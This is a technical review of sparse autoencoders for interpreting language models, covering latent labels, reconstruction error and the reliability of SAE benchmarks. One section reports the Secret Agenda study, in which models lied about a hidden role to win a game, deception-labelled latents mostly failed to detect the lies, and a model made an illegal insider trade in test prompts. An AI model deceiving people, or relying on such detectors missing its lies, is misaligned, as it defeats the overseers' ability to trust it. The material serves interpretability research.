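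The pattern across layers differed in Llama 3.1 8B, which, unlike Gemma 2, has separate matrices for input and output tokens. In its early layers, many latents were clearly linked to input tokens and almost none to output tokens. The share linked to output tokens rose to more than 50% in the last layer. The list of promoted tokens on a feature page is therefore likely to be uninformative for an early Llama latent, even if the latent has a simple meaning.

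Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting latents to zero while the model was running. They paired each latent that had a coherent token group with a control latent that had none but fired on the same token and had a decoder vector of the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, zeroing the first latent changed the score of its top token more than zeroing the control did.

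The experiments also supported the predictions about attention. When the researchers removed latents that should affect what a head looks for, the median change in attention was at least 43 times as large as for the controls. Standard feature pages have no field for this role. A latent that mainly affects attention could therefore get a vague label based on its example texts, and a user might dismiss it as uninterpretable.

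### Words that accompany a concept

If a concept usually appears with certain words, a latent that detects only those words will appear, from its feature page, to detect the concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with reasoning. Earlier studies had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text, but such solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down".

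Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Many of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into ordinary web text. This noticeably increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations in the main results, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

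From each combination, up to 20 latents that passed this test went through a second one. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. The model had up to ten attempts per latent. None of the 248 latents met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan or to formal openings such as "We are given".

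Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose that "wait" has its own direction with a strength of 1, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions and varies from text to text, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the best code subtracts λ/2 = 0.2 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. "Wait" keeps a strength of 0.8, but most of the other directions are set to zero. The rest of the reasoning started with the same total squared strength as "wait" but keeps only about 1% of it. They prove a similar result for TopK.

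The latents were chosen by comparing activations, not by reading labels, so this isn't a test of Neuronpedia's labels. It also leaves open whether groups of latents could represent reasoning together. The second test is demanding because a capable model searches repeatedly for a counterexample to each latent. It would be useful to know how often the same search finds a counterexample to a latent for something simple, such as dogs.

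*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. It compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on the average activation of a longer passage. A person can change plans without saying "wait", and the word can appear where no plan changes, as in "Please wait by the entrance". With such cue words removed, the two ordinary kinds of SAE detected less than 5% of the changes of plan, while the best passage-level SAE detected 66%. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from an ordinary SAE, 17.2% tracked a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The researchers trained all these SAEs themselves, on Qwen3.5 9B, so the percentages may differ for the released suites.

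A label can also mislead when a word has several meanings. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" for astronauts and "space" between someone's teeth. Mainly using their own dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, they checked whether the most active latent on the word was the same in both sentences. TopK and JumpReLU, which give better reconstructions at the same sparsity, did worse overall than plain ReLU. Latents for attention outputs distinguished the meanings more often, as did latents in deeper layers. A page for an early-layer latent may therefore seem to be about outer space only because most of its examples use "space" in that sense.

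### Latents labelled as deception

Safety researchers would like to find a latent that fires when a model lies. Searching a feature atlas for "deception" returns many candidates, but *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that such latents mostly did not fire when models lied.

The study adapted *Secret Hitler*, a party game in which players have hidden roles. Each model received a transcript of earlier rounds in which it was secretly the leader of one side. The other players then asked about its role, and lying was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

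The researchers then examined Gemma Scope latents during these lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only one latent, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. It might also fire when a player in such a game answers honestly, so it would need testing on honest answers before anyone used it to detect lies.

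These labels may be accurate for the texts on the feature pages. Labelling models are mostly given web text, where a latent labelled "deception" can fire on stories about betrayal or articles about fraud. Nothing on the page shows that the latent also fires when the model being studied deceives someone. The same problem could affect labels about honesty, sycophancy or harmful intent.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. The model continued to lie whether they turned the latents down or up. The same tool did stop it from mentioning bananas when they turned down a latent for bananas, so the steering itself worked for at least some topics. (The paper calls the dictionary LlamaScope, but it is Goodfire's SAE and has no connection to the Llama Scope suite.)

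These results are preliminary, and the models may still represent lying internally. The representation could be spread over many latents, captured by a latent with an unrelated label, or missing from the dictionary.

In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the labels and compared all the latents' activations on 149 prompts about insider trading. The activations looked clearly different when the model made the illegal trade than when it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". The prompts also varied in wording, so the difference could reflect what each prompt was about more than what the model decided to do.

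### Checking a single latent

Before relying on a label, a user can test it in four ways. The dog latent from earlier is a convenient example.

**New texts.** The page's examples helped produce the label, so they can't test it. The new texts should include near misses, which have either the word or the concept but not both:

| | About dogs | Not about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "dog" | The dog slept by the fire. | He bought a hot dog at the game. |
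| Doesn't contain "dog" | The spaniel slept by the fire. | The cat slept by the fire. |

A latent for the animal should fire on both sentences in the left column, and a latent for the word on both in the top row. If the animal latent also fires on the cat, its label is probably too narrow, and it may respond to pets in general. It helps to decide in advance what counts as firing. Ma and colleagues counted a near miss as an error if it activated the latent at more than half the highest value on real examples, and a paraphrase as missed if it activated the latent at below 5% of that value. As with detection scores, a handful of sentences is too few to rule out errors.

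The latent fires about 5,400 times in the page's text collection. To check the label across the full activation range, a user can divide the range from zero to the maximum into bands, read a random sample from each without seeing the activations, and count how many are about dogs. The overall percentage should weight each band by its number of firings. If 4,000 of the firings are weak and 30% of those involve dogs, compared with 95% of the other 1,400, then only 47% of all firings involve dogs, even though the top of the page looks almost perfect. Ignoring firings below a threshold would help, but it would also discard any real cases that partial absorption has weakened.

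**Related latents.** If the dog latent misses the spaniel, the user can look for what fires there instead. Neuronpedia's list of similar latents may not include the answer, since an absorbing latent can have a very different direction, as latent 1085 did. A text search on the missed sentence is more reliable because it lists the latents that fire on it. If one of them fires only on "spaniel", the user can test whether it carries part of the dog latent's direction, and whether using both latents fixes the missed cases. A dictionary with a different width or L0 may have a dog latent without this gap.

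**A controlled intervention can test the label.** On texts where the dog latent fires, the user subtracts its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from the residual stream and measures how much the probability of dog-related words falls. The user then repeats the measurement with another latent that fires on the same token, and with a random direction. Both control vectors should be scaled to the length of the dog latent's contribution, because a larger change could have a larger effect regardless of its meaning. The user should also check words such as "cat", in case the latent affects all pets.

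For steering, the user should add the direction while the model processes neutral prompts, at several strengths and again alongside the controls. It isn't enough for the word "dog" to appear more often, because the model could be repeating it. A latent that passes the first three tests but has no more effect than the controls may still be useful for finding text about dogs, though not for making the model write about them.

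## How much of a model's activity do the dictionaries capture?

A reconstruction always differs somewhat from the original activation, and the difference has no latent or feature page. Most teams measure both the size of this difference and its effect on the model's predictions.

### FVU and delta loss

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

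FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than using the mean has an FVU of 1. Researchers often quote 1 − FVU as the share of variance explained.

*Delta loss* is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation and the rest of the model runs as usual:

ΔL = L(x̂) − L(x), where L = −E[log p(next token)]

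The two can disagree because FVU counts an error the same in every direction, while the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give an example using a model's output matrix. If the matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves another unchanged, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error along the second. They also trained SAEs on the same activations from three language models, with and without this stretching. The SAEs trained without it reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 settings, but those trained with it reconstructed the logits better in 17.

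Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites later experiments in which this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore do more damage than most random noise simply because they lie along directions the model uses.

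### Results by site, width and L0

The two measures also compare sites differently. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They suggest this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while a single sublayer adds only a small part of it.

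Suppose the residual stream is the sum of 20 independent contributions, each with a variance of 1. If a dictionary for one contribution has an FVU of 10%, it adds an error of 0.1, or 0.5% of the stream's total variance. If a dictionary for the whole stream has the same FVU, it adds an error of 2, which is 20 times as large. Real contributions are neither equal nor independent, but the same reasoning applies.

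| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Similar FVU at all three; highest delta loss for the residual stream | Same pattern | Residual-stream dictionaries generally do best, including on delta loss |
| Width, at the same L0 | Wider is better | Wider is better | Wider is better |
| L0 | More active latents give lower error | More active latents give lower error | TopK with an L0 of 50 matches or beats ReLU with about 150 |

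The results for Llama Scope and the Google suites conflict on delta loss. Zhengfu He and colleagues suggest that some features are spread over several layers, so a single sublayer's output contains only a fragment of each and is harder to reconstruct. The suites differ in model, training text and firing rule, so it is hard to tell which difference causes the conflict.

Transcoders also did worse than expected in the first Gemma Scope. At the same L0, they raised the loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference, including that transcoders may not scale as well to larger models and that one of the two implementations may contain an error.

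### A worked case from Llama Scope

One of the Llama Scope dictionaries covers the residual stream after layer 15, about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B. It has 128K latents and an L0 of about 50. When He et al. replaced the activations there with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.162.

The unit of the 0.162 increase in loss isn't stated, but language-model losses are usually in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so it would be multiplied by e^0.162 ≈ 1.176, a rise of about 18%. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 15%. If the unit were bits, perplexity would rise by only 12%. Either way, changing a single layer makes the model's predictions noticeably less accurate.

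He and colleagues also report "explained variance", but their formula divides the error by ‖x‖² instead of the variance around the mean. This can give a very different result. If the mean activation has a squared length of 90, the variance around it is 10 and the squared error is 2, their formula gives about 98%. The usual formula gives 80%, because its denominator leaves out the squared length of the mean. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with Gemma Scope's FVU.

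### Scores that one direction dominates

Even a correctly computed FVU can be misleading if most of the variance lies along one direction. This happens in many models because a few tokens, often the first in a text, have extremely large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits FVU into two parts. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction,

FVU = w · FVU(that direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

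Suppose the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the dictionary appears to explain 99.7% of the variance.

The study trained SAEs for ten models. The most extreme case was Qwen 2.5 7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. These SAEs were narrow and trained on only five million tokens, so the released suites may well do better.

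The study also tested released dictionaries by dividing the FVU outside the dominant direction by the total FVU. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is a fair summary.

| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 suite | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | About 1.03 |

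If a typical Gemma Scope 2 dictionary had an FVU of 10%, it would miss about 21% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The Qwen-Scope result depends almost entirely on about 0.8% of activations, which the Qwen Team mostly excluded from training. Evaluations of these dictionaries should exclude those activations too.

Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%. A more reliable solution is to remove that direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Removing the direction helps partly because an ordinary SAE can use nearly all of its 64 active latents on it when a token has a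 massive activation.

### Replacing many layers at once

The figure of 0.162 is for one layer. Describing a whole computation in terms of latents requires replacing activations at many layers, and the errors build up. If each of Llama's 32 layers added 0.162, the total would be about 5.2, which would make perplexity roughly 180 times as high. This is only a rough guide, since neighbouring dictionaries may lose some of the same information, while later ones receive inputs that earlier ones have already distorted.

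In the example with 20 contributions, replacing one adds an error of 0.5% of the stream's variance. Replacing all 20 adds 10% if the errors are independent, and more if they tend to point in the same direction. This calculation still assumes that every sublayer receives its normal input.

A small error in the input can become a larger one at a latent's threshold. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.52 before the firing rule is applied. If an earlier error lowers that value by 0.03, to 0.49, the latent switches off and its whole contribution of 0.52 disappears. The next layer then receives an even less accurate input.

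Circuit analyses often add the part that the dictionary misses back at each step as a separate error term. This keeps the model's output the same, but leaves an uninterpreted vector in the explanation. Engels and colleagues tried to trace the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to the latents of earlier components. The latents predicted only 6% to 10% of the error, depending on the component.

### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

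Some of the error comes from concepts that have no latent because the dictionary is too narrow. In Llama Scope's middle layer, the 128K dictionary has a latent that fires only on Brexit. In the 32K dictionary, the closest match that He and colleagues found is a much more general latent about historical movements. Someone who searched only the smaller dictionary might conclude that Llama has no specific representation of Brexit.

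A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that reduce the average error most. A latent for a simple feature reduces the error by about the feature's frequency multiplied by its squared strength. If the feature has a squared strength of 1 and occurs once in a million tokens, the reduction is 0.000001 per token. A feature with a squared strength of 0.1 that occurs once in 10,000 tokens gives a reduction ten times as large, so it is more likely to get a latent. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet showed this pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, where dictionaries were more likely to have learned the ones that occurred more often.

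Wider dictionaries pick up rarer concepts, but some of their extra latents split existing concepts. Dictionaries of every width tried so far can still leave large gaps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Anthropic reported only that each of its three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the widest with 34 million latents, explained at least 65% of the variance. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

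### Error that more latents may not remove

If missing concepts were the only problem, a wide enough dictionary would solve it. Engels and colleagues tested this by splitting the error into two parts. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

A missing feature with its own direction should mostly show up in this linear part, because a matrix can pick out that direction and copy the feature's strength. The *nonlinear error* is what remains after adding Bx to the reconstruction.

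The matrix typically predicted about half of the variation in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, and this shrinkage explained some of the predictable error but not most of it. As dictionaries became wider at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed about the same across several doublings of width in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It fell somewhat at the other layers tested, but fewer widths were available there.

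The nonlinear error also seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are fairly small. The nonlinear part still affected the model's predictions, raising its loss about as much as expected from its size. A slower method for choosing the active latents reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

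Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, extended the comparison to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering the residual stream at all 68 layers of the two models. Error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, dips, and rises sharply at the end. Raising the L0 lowers the error everywhere but leaves this pattern intact. They describe how error depends on width n with

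error = A · n^(−α) + B

where A and α determine how the error falls with width, and B is a floor that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. At most layers there were only two widths, so they had to assume that B was zero. Five-sixths of the way through the models, α was about 0.15. With that value, doubling the width removes about 10% of the error, and halving the error takes roughly 100 times as many latents. In the middle layers, width helps even less.

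Six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate B. B was higher in layers whose activations varied in more independent ways and lay on more strongly curved surfaces. In 150 artificial datasets, the number of independent ways the data varied mainly determined how quickly error fell as width increased, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat datasets almost perfectly.

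Curvature makes the task harder. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and only one latent may fire at a time. With eight evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius, and with 16 it is about 1.3%. The dictionary therefore needs many latents to represent one property, and each covers only part of the day.

However, the error in this example approaches zero as the number of directions grows, so curvature alone doesn't prove a permanent floor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes this point and adds that a constant in a fitted curve isn't a proven limit for every possible method. Zaher and colleagues also leave open whether the floor would persist at unlimited width. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries were trained on more text than the narrower ones, which makes extrapolation even harder. Whether the floor is permanent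 matters little to someone using today's suites, because a dictionary 100 times as wide isn't available.

### Longer texts and other languages

All these scores depend on the test text, which usually resembles the training text. The choice of text seems to matter little within ordinary English, since Zaher and colleagues found similar error patterns across layers on web pages and on Wikipedia articles.

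Text length has a larger effect. In Gemma Scope, the reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then rises quickly. It keeps rising with position for the residual stream, levels off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs, and peaks around the tenth token for MLP outputs. Averaging over very short texts would therefore understate a residual-stream dictionary's error on long ones.

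He et al. trained the dictionaries on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the L0 rose from 50 to 55. This decline in performance is modest and had roughly levelled off by the end. The test doesn't cover the much longer conversations and agent transcripts that people now give to models.

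Lieberum and colleagues compared delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a public text collection. The dictionaries did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems, but these are short and repetitive, so the result is weak evidence of how the dictionaries would do on long chains of reasoning. They did worst on the European Parliament proceedings mentioned earlier, so users should be especially careful when a dictionary seems to lack a concept in a language other than English.

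### Chat models and special tokens

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, He and colleagues tested the dictionaries they had trained on the base model, using 4,000 chat histories. The dictionary from the worked case raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model. The texts were different, and He and colleagues think predictions on chat data are less sensitive to the dictionary's error, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that the dictionary describes the chat model better. The dictionaries for the last layer transferred less well than the others.

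Gemma Scope's results show why delta loss alone isn't enough. On the chat model's replies, the base-model dictionaries nearly matched the chat dictionaries on delta loss, but their FVU was noticeably worse. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a user who relied on delta loss alone could miss the features that distinguish the chat model from the base model.

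Replacing the activations with their reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Fine-tuning trains the model to write replies, not to predict what users will say, so moving its activations back towards the base model's could improve these predictions. A low or negative delta loss therefore doesn't prove that the reconstruction is accurate.

The published scores for both Google suites leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. When Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 chat dictionaries, they also skipped the marker that opens the user's turn, because its activations are much larger and the same in every document. Anyone studying what a model represents at one of these tokens needs to measure the error there separately. Numerical precision matters less, since running Gemma Scope in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

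### When a search finds no latent

A user who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The concept may be too rare for a dictionary of that width to include, lie in the error the dictionary leaves unexplained, or be clearer at another layer. A more specific latent may also have absorbed it, or its latent may be poorly labeled.

A dictionary can have a good overall score and still miss a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there. It contributes about 0.0005% of the total variance, so a dictionary could miss it completely with almost no change in its FVU. The effect on the average loss could be just as small, even if the concept strongly affects a few answers.

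With labelled examples, a user can check whether the dictionary lost the concept by training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, then testing both on new texts:

- If only the first probe works, the information was in the activations and the dictionary lost it.
- If both work, the latents contain the information, though possibly spread over several of them.
- If neither works, the model may still represent the concept at another layer, or in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

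A working probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, but it is enough to show that an empty search result was misleading.

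## Can benchmarks tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against the right answer. They rely on proxies, most often the reconstruction error at a given L0. A dictionary could do perfectly on this measure by just listing the activations, without explaining anything about them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that a dictionary with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent each.

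### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for SAEs, and its results are browsable on Neuronpedia. It has eight measures:

- *Loss recovered* compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. If zeroing raises the model's loss by 10 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.2, the score is 98%.
- *Automated interpretability* is a detection score for labels, as described earlier.
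- *Sparse probing* selects the one, two or five latents that best distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, and trains a probe on those latents alone.
- *Absorption* extends the first-letter test to cases where the general latent still fires weakly or several latents share its role.
- *RAVEL* edits one fact about something and checks the others. For example, it copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan, while the language spoken there should remain French. The score averages the success of the edit and the preservation of the other facts.
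- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe for profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time on balanced data, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one probe, say for nurses, and subtracts the average damage to the probes for other professions from the damage to that one.
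- *Unlearning* suppresses latents related to biology and tests whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at other subjects.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that reconstruction scores didn't reliably predict the other results. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations better. Wider dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and label scores, but for most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR.

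They advise against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Several of the measures need labelled data, so they cover only labelled concepts, such as professions, languages and product reviews. A good result on these is weak evidence that a dictionary has a usable latent for, say, deception.

### Rerunning the same test

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited five of these measures, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit leaves out unlearning and absorption. (Chanin helped to build the absorption measure.)

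The first check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary (64K latents, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B), changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise.

| Measure | Average score | Variation between runs | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
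| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. TPP's variation is so high partly because its average is close to zero, but its standard deviation is also about ten times that of the best probing measure.

The last column is for someone who runs a test once on each of two dictionaries. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.800 on the larger probing test and B scores 0.805. The standard deviation of one score is 0.002, so that of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, Chanin multiplies by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

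2.78 × √2 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008

The gap of 0.005 is smaller than this, so it isn't good evidence that B is better. If the user ran the test five times on each dictionary and compared the averages, the same method would give a threshold of about 0.003, and a gap of 0.005 would be good evidence. (The paper's rounded figures for repeated runs are somewhat lower than its formula implies.) Most of these tests take 20 to 40 minutes on one high-end GPU, so repeating them is practical. On TPP, one dictionary could score nearly twice as high as another without the difference being reliable.

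The thresholds are only a rule of thumb for other dictionaries, since the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four that Chanin tested. They also cover only the noise in the test, so a reliable gap shows that B scores higher than A, but not that B's training method is better. Training with another seed could have given a different result.

### Snapshots during training

Next, Chanin trained four deliberately different dictionaries, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Chanin trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and tested 28 snapshots of it. A sensible measure should mostly rise during training.

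SCR and TPP scores fell for all four dictionaries when the test removed 50 or more latents. TPP scores rose when the test removed ten or fewer. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even at SCR's standard setting of ten latents.

A falling score doesn't on its own prove that a measure is faulty, because longer training could actually make concepts harder to isolate, for example through absorption. But a researcher who used these measures to decide when to stop training would often choose a barely trained dictionary with much worse reconstruction and probing scores.

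Some measures also separated the four dictionaries more clearly than others. The spread between dictionaries was about 14 times the fluctuation between snapshots for squared error, five to seven times for the larger probing test, and only 1.8 times for label scores.

Researchers more often compare dictionaries that differ in one setting. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, with three seeds per variant. Chanin then split the variation in each of 34 scores (the measures at their various settings) into parts due to the variant, the seed and the snapshot. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand. Four of the seven were basic statistics such as squared error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other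 three were RAVEL and the larger probing test with one latent and with five.

On the smaller probing test with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the seed for 71%. A researcher who trained each variant once and chose the highest scorer would mostly be choosing a favorable seed. The measures also ranked the four variants inconsistently, with an average correlation of 0.08 between rankings, compared with 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries.

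This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries. They did best on five measures in SAEBench, but Chanin recommends against using two of these, SCR and TPP. Their advantages on absorption, probing and RAVEL don't depend on SCR or TPP.

### Synthetic data with known features

A stable measure can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions. Most of the features are rare, and some occur only when a more general one does. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of five designs on this data and scored each by how closely its directions matched the true ones.

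Sparse probing with 16 latents tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the task. On the easiest task, however, almost all the dictionaries had an accuracy above 99%, even though the quality of their directions varied widely. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 when it removed ten latents and −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with ten, SCR ranked an artificial dictionary with the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This check can't cover label scores or RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

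In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs themselves on synthetic data. The synthetic activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and L0. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

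The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance, so decent reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right directions. The percentages probably don't apply to language models. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is much denser than the 50 to 100 active latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, and TopK had no comparable advantage on real activations.

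Synthetic results can also depend heavily on how the researchers generate the data. When Chanin changed how often the features occur or how much their strengths vary, SCR's correlation at its standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained dictionaries per version. Xiao and Wilson reversed the ranking of two training set-ups by changing only how they scaled the true features. The first set-up scored 0.84 to the second's 0.50 on one version of the data, and 0.48 to 0.84 on another. A synthetic test can show that a measure fails in a simple case, but it can't show which dictionary is best for Gemma.

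### Dictionaries for random language models

Another way to test a measure is to apply it where there should be little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The activations of the random copies can't contain concepts learned in training.

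Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each dictionary, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while those for the smallest models were further apart. Reconstruction scores were often similar between the trained and random versions too.

A further control, in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, suggests why. Label scores fell almost to chance. In the ordinary random models, a token has the same starting vector wherever it appears, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find it. One latent in an untrained Pythia model fires on "papers", and another on "trainers". Such latents are easy to label correctly, but they describe the input text rather than anything the model has computed from it.

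Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random ones latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that the average label score does not show.

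Earlier studies had more reassuring results. Label scores separated trained from random weights in Anthropic's one-layer model, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare the way concepts in text are.

### Dictionaries with random parts

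Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and fixed, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate each latent are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

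The table shows average results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Label scores were 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

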